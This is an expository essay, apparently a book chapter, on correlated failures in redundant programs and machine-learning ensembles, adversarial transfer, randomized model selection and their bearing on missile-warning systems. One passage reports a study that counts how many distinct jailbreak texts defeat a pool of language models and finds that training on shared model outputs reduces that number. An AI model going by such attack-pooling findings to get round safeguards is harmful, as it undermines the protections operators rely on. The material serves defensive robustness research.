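The same problem arose decades ago in ordinary software. Engineers proposed guarding against programming errors in aircraft and nuclear reactors by having several teams write the same program separately and having the system follow the majority. Estimates of the benefit usually assumed that the programs would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this assumption is usually wrong, even if the teams never communicate.

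They imagined the whole population of programs that people might write for a task. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on it, so θ measures how difficult the input is. If we pick two programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two programs fail independently, the chance that both fail is the square of the mean failure probability. The actual chance is higher by the variance of the failure probability across inputs, which is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Most tasks have easy and hard inputs, so separately written programs will usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

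Suppose each program fails half the time on the same 2 percent of inputs and never on the rest. The mean failure rate is then 1 percent. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.01 percent of inputs, but the actual rate is 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.5 percent, fifty times higher. The error correlation between the two programs is about 0.5, even though they were developed separately.

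A majority vote doesn't help in this example. On a hard input, each program is as likely to fail as to succeed, and so is the majority of any odd number of them. The system fails on 1 percent of inputs whether it uses one program or twenty-one. Voting helps if fewer than half of the programs fail on a hard input. If a tenth of them fail, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8 percent of hard inputs with three programs and 0.9 percent with five. If 60 percent fail, it is wrong on 65 percent with three and 68 percent with five, so adding programs makes the system worse.

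Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a case they considered more realistic, in which about 99 percent of inputs cause no program to fail and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of the programs to fail. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs reduces this rate about a hundredfold, while the assumption of independent failures predicts a reduction of more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would require seventeen programs instead of five.

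These averages describe accidental failures, but an attacker can choose the input and will choose one with a high θ. In the example where 2 percent of inputs are hard, an attacker who knows which ones are hard can raise the chance of a failure from 1 percent to 50 percent without knowing anything about the particular programs in use. Against such an attacker, an ensemble's average failure rate matters much less than whether any single input would make most of its members fail.

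### Twenty-seven versions of an anti-missile program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on a task close to missile warning. An aerospace company supplied the task, a simple but realistic part of an anti-missile system. The program reads radar reflections, checks them against fifteen conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted.

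They then ran all 27 versions on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. The versions were very reliable; six never failed, and only four failed in more than one case per thousand. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if the versions failed independently. In two of those cases, eight versions failed together.

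In the published counts, a version failed in about 700 cases on average, and a pair of versions failed together in about 13, so a second program caught the great majority of the first one's errors. But if the versions had failed independently, as the standard calculation assumes, a pair would have failed together in fewer than one case.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The specification did not cause either mistake. The shared faults did not come from one university's teaching either, because they appeared in programs from both universities. The program written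 by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

Knight and Leveson offered two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people get the same parts wrong. Testing may also catch the unusual mistakes and leave the typical ones, which are more likely to be shared. If the second explanation is right, a demanding acceptance test improves each program but makes the remaining faults more alike.

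The experiment has limits. Most of the programmers were students with little professional experience, the programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and the inputs were random instead of chosen by an adversary. Knight and Leveson suggested that a system might still reach the reliability it needs with more versions, using Eckhardt and Lee's model to work out how many.

### How failures transfer between learned models

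Learned models have even more in common than programs written to one specification, because they often learn from the same examples. This probably helps explain transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool others.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, measured how well more than a hundred published attack methods transfer between networks. In one set of tests, they altered 1,000 photographs to fool the network ResNet-50, changing each pixel by at most about 6 percent of its range. They then tested the altered photographs on other networks that had not been used in the attack. The table gives the share of photographs that each network got wrong, for an early attack method and a much more effective recent one.

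| Network | Early method | Recent method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, the network under attack | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| VGG-16, a similar design | 36.5% | 84.6% |
| Inception-v3, a similar design | 17.7% | 81.9% |
| Swin, a different design | 15.7% | 70.9% |
| ViT, a different design | 7.5% | 46.3% |

The first three are convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small patches, while Swin and ViT are transformers, which relate distant parts of the picture more directly. The attacks transferred less well to the transformers, so differences in design give some protection, but the result depends heavily on the attack. With the early method, ResNet-50 and ViT seem to share few blind spots, but the recent method fooled ViT with almost half of the photographs. A test that finds little transfer may therefore only show that the attack was weak.

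An attacker has much more room to alter a photograph than a missile track, so the rates measured on photographs don't apply to missile warning. But two teams building missile-warning models probably still can't show that their models are independent just by choosing different designs.

### Training models to fail differently

Developers can also try to train the models so that attacks transfer less between them. Most methods work on the models' gradients, the directions in which a small change to the input raises each model's error fastest. If two models have similar gradients, a change that raises one model's error will also raise the other's. If φ is the angle between the gradients, a change of size ε aimed at the first model raises the second model's error in proportion to ε cos φ. When the gradients are at right angles, cos φ is zero, and the change has almost no effect on the second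 model.

An ensemble of different models protects well against an attacker who knows only one of them, but much less against one who knows them all. An attacker who knows them all can choose a change that partly follows every model's gradient. If n models have gradients of equal length at right angles to each other, the best such compromise still affects each model 1/√n times as much as an attack aimed at that model alone. The attacker therefore needs a change twice as large to fool four models, and ten times as large to fool a hundred. This calculation holds only for small changes, but it shows why diversity alone is a fairly weak defense against an informed attacker.

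*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) describes three well-known methods for training ensembles, which appeared between 2019 and 2021. ADP encourages the members to give more varied predictions by adding to the training objective a term based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. DVERGE measures how much the members' weaknesses overlap and trains them to reduce that overlap. TRS penalizes members whose gradients point in similar directions.

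Making each model in an ensemble harder to fool can also make an input that fools one model more likely to fool the others. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) reports this trade-off for models that are harder to fool because their outputs change only gradually as the input changes. A training method called LOTOS is designed to avoid the problem by making corresponding layers in different models respond most strongly to different patterns. A developer who improved each model separately, without checking whether the same inputs fooled several of them, might gain less protection than expected from the individual test results.

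### From early ensembles to current defenses

The first ensemble defenses did well in their developers' tests but failed in later ones. In 2017, Warren He and colleagues used small changes to the input to fool three defenses that each combined several weaker ones. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke a series of newer defenses, including ADP. Both groups used adaptive attacks, designing each one with full knowledge of the defense. Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that the early ensembles, which relied on rules of thumb to make their members diverse, were weak.

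An adaptive test is much harder to pass because the attacker can search for a change that works on the whole ensemble. A developer who attacks only one member, or uses an attack designed for ordinary models, may be measuring how poorly the attack suits the defense. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) report an experiment that shows how large the difference can be. Their defense puts four small filters in front of an image classifier and sends each image through one of them, chosen at random. During training, they penalize filters that lead to similar gradients. They also trained the filters without this penalty to see what it contributed. The table shows the accuracy of one classifier on altered images.

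| Training | Attacker unaware of the filters | Attacker aware of the filters |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 75.7% | 3.7% |
| With the penalty | 76.2% | 53.8% |

The two versions performed about the same under an attack designed without considering the filters, but training for diversity clearly helped against the adaptive attack. The defense kept much of its accuracy with that training and was almost useless without it. Across four classifiers, the full defense was 48 to 57 percent accurate under the adaptive attack, compared with 80 to 85 percent on normal images.

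Those scores are still too optimistic. The attack estimated the effect of the random choice by averaging over five draws. When Guesmi and Shafique used twenty draws on one of the classifiers, accuracy fell from 57.6 to 38.6 percent and had not leveled off. They also limited the change to each pixel to about 1.6 percent of its range, and accuracy was lower when they allowed more. All four filters also feed the same classifier, so they share any blind spot in it that none of them removes.

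Certified defenses offer guarantees that don't depend on whether somebody finds a better attack. In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) train several networks on images with different amounts of random noise. To classify an image, their system adds fresh noise many times and takes the ensemble's most common answer. If that answer is common enough, the system returns it with a radius and guarantees, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, that no change to the image smaller than the radius can alter the answer. Otherwise, it gives no answer. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the networks.

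CEAR also deals with the problem of one very confident member. One of its two voting methods uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the members' outputs, so a minority of extreme outputs can't move the result far. The other gives more weight to networks that did better in validation tests. On three standard sets of small images, Sadig and colleagues report higher certified accuracy on average than earlier methods and less transfer of attacks between members.

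A guarantee of this kind is valuable, but it ensures only that the answer will stay the same, and that answer may be wrong. It also covers only small changes to a particular input. A state planning to evade a missile-warning system could fly an unusual trajectory or use an unfamiliar motor, which might change the track far more than any certified radius allows. A spoofer might build a false signal from scratch. DRIFT has the same limitation because its tests also start from a normal image and allow only small changes.

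### Counting the attacks needed to defeat a pool of models

In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues proposed systemic adversarial robustness, a measure of how many different tricks an attacker would need to defeat most of a group of models. Testing the models one at a time shows only how easy each is to fool, and transfer rates show only how often an input that fools one model also fools another.

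The measure covers every version of an ordinary input altered within a fixed limit, each of which fools some set of models in the pool. It is the smallest number of altered versions that together fool a chosen share of the models, divided by the size of the pool. In a pool of 20 with a target of 85 percent, the attacker has to fool 17 models. If one altered input fools all 17, the score is 1/20, or 0.05. If each model needs its own altered input, the score is 17/20, or 0.85. If no set of altered inputs reaches the target, the score is 1.

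Finding the smallest set of altered inputs can take far too long, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues approximate it. They search for one input that fools as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. A better search might find a smaller set, so the result can make a pool of models look safer than it is.

They first applied the measure to classifiers of handwritten digits, in three pools of 20 models each:

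| Pool | What differed between the models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | Only the random starting values | 98.0% |
| Medium diversity | Also the selection and distortion of the training images, and other training settings | 98.3% |
| High diversity | Also the design of the network | 99.2% |

The high-diversity pool needed substantially more distinct attacks than the other two when the changes were small, and it kept an advantage when they were larger. This fits the results on transfer, but diversity may not be the only reason. The new designs in the high-diversity pool may also have been harder to fool individually, which would raise the pool's score too. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

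A second experiment comes closer to doing so. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a teacher network to read digits with 99.5 percent accuracy. They had it label 240,000 new images and trained the 20 models from the high-diversity pool on those labels. As this training went on, an attacker needed substantially fewer distinct inputs to fool 85 percent of the pool, although the individual models remained about as easy to fool as before.

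This makes sense because the two tests measure different things. The individual test lets the attacker build an input for one model and records only whether it fools that model. Training on the teacher's labels presumably pulled the models' decision boundaries toward the teacher's, so their weak points moved closer together without changing size. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the mean of θ stayed about the same while its variance grew.

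Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, where an attack is a piece of text that gets a model to comply with a harmful request. They trained a pool of ten small models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The models' average individual robustness fell by 5 percent, while the pool's score fell by 15 percent. In a pool of eight larger models from five developers, an attacker originally needed an average of 5.4 attacks to defeat all eight. That number fell to 4.1 after training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and to 3.8 after further training on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

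The score doesn't directly measure whether a majority vote would fail. It counts a model as fooled if any one of several inputs fools it, but defeating a vote takes a single input that fools most of the models. In a pool of 20, one input that fools 17 models would certainly defeat the vote. If the attacker needs two inputs to reach 17, one of them must fool at least nine, which is just short of a majority. If it takes four, we know only that one of them fools at least five. We can therefore treat a low score as a warning about an ensemble and a high score as mild reassurance.

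The result is also relevant to CEAR, whose networks all learn from one teacher's labels. The different noise levels are meant to keep the networks diverse, and Sadig and colleagues measured less transfer than in earlier methods. But training each network on labels from a different source might reduce transfer further.

### What one shared missile simulator could do

Missile-warning models probably depend partly on simulation, because there has been no real nuclear missile attack to learn from. If several contractors build models for an ensemble, it would be cheap and convenient to give them all the same simulator. The models could then share the simulator's errors even if their designs differ.

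The teacher in the digit experiment sometimes gives real images the wrong label. A simulator's labels are right because each track is generated as a missile or as something else, but the tracks may be unrealistic, and some kinds of launch may be missing altogether. The digit experiment shows that a common source of training data can make the blind spots of very different models overlap, but not how strongly a simulator would do so.

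Suppose an ensemble has three models, and any simulator has a 20 percent chance of leaving out a certain unusual kind of launch. A model misses that kind of launch if its simulator left it out and catches it otherwise.

| Chance of missing the unusual launch | One shared simulator | Three independent simulators |
|---|---|---|
| A given model | 20% | 20% |
| At least two models, so that a majority vote fails | 20% | 10.4% |
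| All three models | 20% | 0.8% |

Each model is equally likely to miss the launch in both columns, so a perfect test of the individual models would show no difference between the columns. With one simulator, the ensemble is no better than a single model. With three, a majority vote halves the risk of a miss, and there is very little chance that every model misses the launch.

The real difference would be smaller. Separate simulators rely on some of the same intelligence about foreign missiles, so their omissions wouldn't be independent. Models with different designs might also respond differently to a launch absent from their training data, so a shared simulator might do less harm than the table suggests. The attacker designs the missiles, though, so it may know which kinds of launch foreign simulators are likely to leave out.

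The models may also share a vulnerability to spoofing. If the simulator makes harmless events too simple, all the models may learn that one easily imitated feature is enough to identify a missile. They would then all classify a false signal with that feature as a missile.

Testing models on the same simulator used to train them would hide the problem, because the test would leave out the same launches as the training data. Developers could instead test on a second simulator built by a separate team. They could also repeat the digit experiment with missile tracks, counting the distinct attacks needed against models that share a simulator and against models that don't. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for missile warning, though a government could have done one in secret.

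### What an ensemble costs in computing power

An ensemble of four similar models needs about four times the computing power of one, because every model processes every input. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, the most robust conventional ensembles need four to five times as much computation as a single network of the same design. These ensembles use adversarial training, in which models learn from inputs altered to fool them. Adversarial training also works on a single network, so an ensemble can be compared with one larger model.

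Dbouk and Shanbhag's results on small photographs allow that comparison. They tested three network designs, each alone and in an ensemble of four.

| Classifier | Operations per image | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-20 | 81 million | 73.2% | 42.0% |
| Four ResNet-20s | 324 million | 77.0% | 46.3% |
| One MobileNetV1 | 312 million | 79.0% | 46.2% |
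| Four MobileNetV1s | 1.2 billion | 80.1% | 49.4% |
| One ResNet-18 | 1.1 billion | 81.0% | 48.7% |

Four copies of the smallest design are about four percentage points more accurate under attack than one. But a single MobileNetV1 does equally well with slightly less computation, and it is better on normal images. The same is roughly true one step up, where a single ResNet-18 comes within a point of four MobileNetV1s. Dbouk and Shanbhag take such results to mean that current ensembles of this type are obsolete for anyone who wants both robustness and efficiency. (Drawing one member at random for each input avoids most of the extra computation.)

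Missile tracks contain far less data than images, so computing power is probably not the main constraint in missile warning, and running five models instead of one should be affordable. Separate training data, simulators and development teams would cost much more, but they are what would give the models different blind spots. If all the models learn from the same data, the money may be better spent on one larger model with adversarial training, which would also be simpler to test. Neither option would help with a kind of launch missing from the data.

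## Choosing the deciding model at random

In a randomized ensemble, a random draw picks the model that decides each case. Even an attacker who knows every model's blind spots can't be sure that exploiting one will work.

### The game between defender and attacker

Researchers usually treat random model selection as a game. The defender first gives each model m a probability pₘ. The attacker, which knows the models and their probabilities, then picks one input x′ from those it can produce. Finally, the defender draws the model that judges x′. The attacker cannot see the draw in advance or influence it.

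In each case, the attacker's best choice is the input that fools the models with the largest total probability. The risk of the randomized ensemble is the average of that total over all cases:

R = average over cases of max over x′ of Σ pₘ · [model m is wrong on x′],

where the bracket equals 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. A risk of 0.4 means that the best possible attacker causes an error 40 percent of the time.

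Suppose a system picks between two models with equal probability, and an attacker could fool either one. Random choice doesn't help if the same input fools both. If each model needs a different input, the attacker has to guess which model will be used and will be right half the time. This resembles matching pennies, a game in which one player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails and the other guesses which. The player hiding the coin will lose by always picking heads if the opponent knows it, but will lose only half the time by picking at random.

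Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) turn this comparison into a formula in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. Their "matching penny gap" for a case is the total probability of the models an attacker could fool one at a time, minus the largest total probability of models that a single input can fool at once. The risk of a random draw equals the average risk of its models minus the average gap, so the draw is never worse than the average of its models. It beats the best model only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the models' average risk and the best model's risk.

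Choosing at random does not help with every set of models. Suppose the defender uses a single detector and randomizes only its alarm threshold. A disguised missile that scores below a low threshold also scores below every higher one, so the attacker never has to choose which threshold to evade. In this game, a random threshold is no better than the best fixed one.

### Why a random draw might beat any fixed classifier

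The best-known argument for randomizing comes from Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They add one assumption to the game, that the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering inputs, which could represent computing time or the risk of discovery. The attacker then alters an input only when doing so will change the answer.

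With this assumption, no pair of fixed strategies is stable, just as in the spam and fraud game that Roussillon and Loiseau analyzed. Whenever the defender moves the decision boundary to stop an attack, the attacker can attack the new boundary. Pinot and colleagues conclude that no fixed classifier is the best defense against every attack. The same proof also shows that an attack designed to work on any classifier is never as good as one tailored to the classifier in use.

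Pinot and colleagues illustrate the benefit of choosing a classifier at random with an example of points on a plane. Against the best ordinary classifier, the attacker succeeds on eight points. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which stops five of these attacks but makes four others possible, so the attacker succeeds on seven. Choosing with equal probability between the original classifier and one built to resist the attack halves the attacker's success rate on six of the original eight points. It also lets the attacker succeed half the time on three new points. The expected number of successes is 8 − 3 + 1.5 = 6.5. They prove that a suitably weighted random choice between two such classifiers beats any fixed classifier in their game.

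They also built a practical version with two image classifiers. The first received adversarial training, and the second was trained on images altered to fool the first. On a standard set of small photographs, the pair got 55 percent right under attack, compared with 42 percent for a single classifier with adversarial training. The pair was slightly less accurate on normal photographs, at 80 percent compared with 83 for the single classifier.

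*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the attack used to measure this improvement could miss alterations that fool one of the two classifiers. Under an attack designed for random draws, the pair did worse than the single classifier. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns ideal classifiers and an attacker who is penalized for each change. But it shows that a random draw can make a weak defense look strong, because it interferes with the test as well as the attacker.

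### When a draw between two models helps

In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when randomizing between two models reduces the risk. This depends on how often the attacker can fool each model separately but can't fool both with the same input. In the table's example, model A has a risk of 0.50 and model B a risk of 0.46.

| What the attacker can do | Share of cases | Risk from model A | Risk from model B | Risk from an even draw |
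|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool both models with one input | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Fool either model, but only with different inputs | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Fool only model A | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Fool neither model | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

The draw helps in the second row, where the attacker has to guess. It hurts in the third row, where using model B every time would have prevented the error. If r₁ and r₂ are the two risks and s is the share of cases in the second row, an even draw has a risk of

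(r₁ + r₂ − s) / 2.

With s = 0.10, the risk from randomizing is 0.43, lower than with either model alone. If s were only 0.03, the risk would be 0.465, and the defender would do better to use model B every time. Randomizing helps only if s is larger than the difference between the two models' risks, here 0.04. Equal probabilities are then best; otherwise, the defender does best by always using the better model.

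An even draw between two models can't reduce the risk below half that of the weaker model, because the attacker can always concentrate on that model and will face it half the time. In the example, that minimum is 0.25. If one model's risk is less than half the other's, the defender should use that model alone. With n equally good models, the minimum is 1/n of their common risk, but reaching it would require that no input ever fool two of them. Attacks transfer between image classifiers, which suggests that this is unrealistic, and the gains that Dbouk and Shanbhag measured on such classifiers were small.

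The theorem also suggests a weakness in the design that Pinot and colleagues used. Their second classifier was trained to resist attacks on the first, but not attacks on itself. If it was much easier to fool than the first, the difference in risk could outweigh the benefit of choosing between them at random. Two models that are both hard to fool, and in different ways, would work better, but a voting ensemble needs the same kind of models.

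### Repeated tries and fixed noise

The game above measures the average result of one attempt, but an attacker who can try again needs only one success. If a randomized detector classifies a certain input correctly with probability p, it classifies all N copies of that input correctly with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.99, that probability falls to 50 percent after 69 tries. A fixed detector gives the same answer every time, so repeating an input doesn't help the attacker.

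Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. They studied image defenses that add random noise to a picture before classifying it, which amounts to drawing one classifier at random from a very large set of slightly different ones. One defense classifies many noisy copies of the picture and takes the most common answer. Its accuracy fell as the attacker resubmitted the same picture, even with 100 copies per decision. A version that reused the same noise every time kept its accuracy.

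Replacing the random noise with fixed noise made almost no difference to two of the three defenses under a standard attack. The third defense adds noise to the picture and then uses another model to clean it. With random noise, it got 88 percent of the pictures right under attack, and with one fixed noise pattern it got 67 percent. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83 percent, and cycling through three matched the random version.

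Lucas and colleagues take these results as evidence that the strength comes mostly from the cleaning and averaging. That seems right, but the fall from 88 to 67 percent is too large to ignore. Some of it may reflect the test attack's difficulty with noise that kept changing, which would mean that 88 percent was too optimistic. They make a similar point when they recommend fixed defenses as easier to test.

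Two papers from 2026 also suggest that persistent attackers can remove much of the benefit of randomness. *Dashed Line Defense* protects an image classifier against attackers who submit many altered pictures and study the scores it returns. The paper rejects a randomized version of its defense because an attacker who repeated queries could defeat it with only about five times as many queries. *Random Logit Scaling* tests a defense that randomly rescales the classifier's scores. An attacker who averaged several answers to the same query succeeded almost 80 percent of the time against one earlier random defense and about 70 percent against two others. The new defense did better, and a wider range of random factors forced the attacker to use more queries.

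A missile-warning system doesn't return scores to outsiders, so an attacker couldn't study it this way. The nag factor still applies to spoofing. If a false signal fools half of the models and a new model is drawn for each attempt, a single attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, but five attempts have a 97 percent chance of at least one success. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that their analysis concerns average accuracy, not repeated attempts. The average is the more relevant measure for evasion, because a nuclear first strike offers no second try.

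### Replacing the draw with a fixed vote

For a yes-or-no decision in the basic game, some fixed rule always does at least as well as a random draw. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove this by comparing a defender who picks one of M models with equal probability to M voting rules that use the same models. The first rule sounds the alarm if at least one model reports an attack, the second if at least two do, and so on up to all M. The risk of the random draw is exactly the average of the risks of these rules, so at least one rule has a risk no higher than the draw's.

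With two models, the fixed rules are OR and AND. If all the cases in the earlier table are real attacks, the OR rule misses an attack only when one input fools both models, so its risk is 0.36. The AND rule misses an attack whenever the attacker can fool either model, so its risk is 0.50. The average of these risks is 0.43, the same as the risk of the even draw. For spoofing, the two rules' risks are swapped. A random draw is a compromise between AND and OR, and however the defender weighs missed attacks against false alarms, either AND or OR does at least as well as the draw.

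This result appears to contradict Pinot and colleagues because the two papers make different assumptions. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues let the attacker alter any input within a limit without penalty, so even a small chance of success makes an attack worthwhile. If attacking carries a penalty, a half chance of success may not justify it, and choosing the model at random can then prevent attacks that a fixed rule would not. The same difference explains why Roussillon and Loiseau found that a random choice among thresholds was the best defense in their game, although random thresholds are useless when attacks carry no penalty. The theoretical case for randomizing a yes-or-no alarm therefore depends mostly on deterrence.

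The result also doesn't extend to decisions with more than two answers. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases in which choosing a classifier at random has a much lower risk than using any fixed classifier. This could apply to a model that has to identify the type of missile, but whether to raise the alarm is still a yes-or-no question.

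*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for a different problem, in which an adversary corrupts the training data. A random predictor can have an advantage there if a single input accounts for a large share of all cases, because a fixed predictor must always give that input the same answer. If no input is that common, developers can turn the random predictor into a fixed one with about the same error. Real missile tracks are rarely identical, so by this standard a fixed predictor would usually be enough.

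*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) gives a general method for converting a randomized classifier into a deterministic one. The developer draws many classifiers at random in advance, keeps them all, and classifies every input by their majority vote. If each allowed alteration of an input fools clearly less than half of the possible classifiers, then with enough draws the majority will very probably be right on every allowed alteration.

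The number of classifiers that the proof requires is

t = (100 / η²) · log(A / δ),

where A is the number of alterations available to the attacker, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and η is the margin below one half. Suppose there are a million possible alterations, none of which fools more than 40 percent of the draws, so that η = 0.1. For δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 184,000 classifiers. The constant of 100 makes this very cautious, and far fewer worked in an experiment. Ahmadi and colleagues trained 11 image classifiers with fixed random filters and compared their majority vote with a vote over 30 fresh random draws from an earlier defense. The fixed group got 63.0 percent right under one standard attack, against 62.5 percent for the fresh draws, and 67.0 against 65.9 percent under another.

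These differences are small, and the second attack is normally stronger, so the higher accuracy against it suggests that the tests didn't find the worst alterations. The experiment still supports the claim that fixing the random choices in advance need not make a classifier easier to fool. But the guarantee gives no protection if an alteration fools half or more of the draws. Adding voters then no longer helps, while a random draw would still sometimes pick a model that isn't fooled.

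### One raid of ten missiles

The comparison between drawing one model at random and taking a vote is different for a single large attack. Suppose a warning system has ten models, and an attacker has found a disguise that works equally well on all ten missiles in a raid. The table gives the chance that none of the missiles sets off the alarm. Its numbers are only illustrative, since nobody outside government knows how many models a real disguise would fool.

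| Models the disguise fools | One draw for the whole raid | Separate draw for each missile | Majority vote | Any model can raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 0.00001% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 0.1% | Tie | 0% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 11% | 100% | 0% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the disguise fools half the models, a system that draws one model for a whole raid of ten missiles has a 50 percent chance of missing the raid. If it draws separately for each missile, it misses all ten only if every draw picks a fooled model, which has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. How often the system draws therefore matters more than whether it draws at all. If it draws a model once and uses it for a month, any raid that month faces only a single draw.

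Separate draws help because several different models judge the ten missiles, and one detection is enough. The defender could get much the same benefit by assigning models to missiles in a fixed order. Randomness helps further only if the attacker could otherwise predict which model will judge which missile and disguise each missile accordingly. Letting any model raise the alarm protects even better against evasion, but it makes spoofing easier and adds false alarms. Separate draws have the same problem to a lesser degree. If a false signal imitates ten missiles and fools half the models, there is a 99.9 percent chance that at least one of the ten will be judged real.

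An alarm is also less useful if it omits most of the attack. If the system draws a model separately for each missile, and a disguise fools half the models, it would report five of the ten missiles on average, and two or fewer about 5 percent of the time. In 1983, Petrov doubted the Soviet satellite warning partly because it showed only five missiles. A commander who expected a real attack to be large might dismiss a partial report for the same reason.

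In the last row, the disguise fools every model, perhaps because they all learned from the same simulator, so choosing one at random doesn't help. The table also covers only one type of sensor, so it leaves out anything a radar might add.

### Whether uncertainty deters an attacker

A one-in-two chance of detection is poor for a warning system, but it could be enough to deter the attack. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) describes how this could work when people try to game automated decisions, for example by altering their data to get a loan. The lender announces a set of classifiers and the probability of using each, then draws one at random for each applicant. Applicants alter their data only if the expected gain is larger than the cost.

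Choosing between two classifiers at random can reduce gaming in three ways. Some applicants are able to fool one classifier but not both, so they succeed half as often. Others give up because a 50% chance isn't worth the effort. A third group already has a 50% chance without altering anything and doesn't find it worthwhile to raise it. The second effect matters most for a surprise attack.

In tests, choosing between two classifiers with equal probability was more accurate than always using the best single one, by up to 15 percentage points on house-price data, 8 on loan data and 13 on card-fraud data. These gains appeared only when altering the data was moderately difficult. When it was very easy, everyone did it with or without random choice, and when it was very difficult, nobody did. Using more than two classifiers brought little further benefit.

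Geary and Gouk also compared the draw with keeping a single classifier secret. Secrecy worked as well or better at first, but on the card-fraud data its advantage disappeared within 100 observations, once applicants shared their results. The draw remained effective because knowing the probabilities doesn't reveal which classifier will be drawn next. An attacker has no such stream of observations from a missile-warning system, so secrecy should last longer there. But a spy or a stolen file could end it at once, and the attacker still couldn't predict which model a random draw would choose.

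These results come from people with modest stakes, while a government considering a nuclear first strike has far more to lose. Suppose an undetected strike is worth V to the attacker, a detected one costs L, and not attacking is worth zero. If q is the chance of going undetected, attacking makes sense only if

qV − (1 − q)L > 0, or q > L / (V + L).

If failure would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, the attacker needs to be more than 99 percent sure of success to attack. A draw that reduces q to 50 percent would be a very strong deterrent, but so would a 2 percent chance that the disguise fails for some other reason. An attacker this cautious would probably already hesitate, since it can't test the disguise on the real system and may face retaliation from submarines even if the warning system fails. Randomizing makes a difference only if the attacker is otherwise almost certain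 of success.

In a crisis, the attacker may also believe that war is coming anyway. If it expects a loss of D from not attacking, the condition becomes q > (L − D) / (V + L). With V = 1, L = 99 and D = 60, the attacker needs only a chance above 39 percent of going undetected, so a one-in-two draw no longer deters it. Uncertainty is therefore least reliable as a deterrent when a first strike is most likely. Geary and Gouk expect risk-averse people to be deterred more strongly than their model predicts. Governments are usually risk-averse, but a frightened one may see waiting as the greater risk.

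Deterrence also requires the attacker to know that the deciding model is chosen at random. A government could announce that it chooses among several models without revealing what they are, much as Reagan's directive was meant to leave Soviet planners unsure of the US response. Outsiders would have to trust that the announcement was true. Geary and Gouk suggest audits or publicly verifiable random numbers to show that a lender makes the random draws it has announced, but a military would be very unlikely to let a rival's auditors inspect its warning software.

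### Whether a defender can accept a known chance of a miss

Choosing the deciding model at random guards against disguises the defender doesn't know about. If a disguise fools five of the ten models, a random draw will miss that kind of attack half the time, but a fixed model might miss it every time. Nobody would knowingly leave such a weakness in place. If the defender knew about the disguise, engineers could retrain the five models it fools or let the others decide.

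A simple calculation shows how much protection a random draw adds. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of having found a blind spot in any given model, independently of the others, and each disguise fools only one model. With one fixed model, the attacker has a working disguise 10 percent of the time. With an even draw among five models, the attacker has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, chance of having a disguise for at least one of them, but the draw has only a one-in-five chance of picking the model that the disguise fools. The overall chance of a miss is therefore 41 / 5, or about 8 percent.

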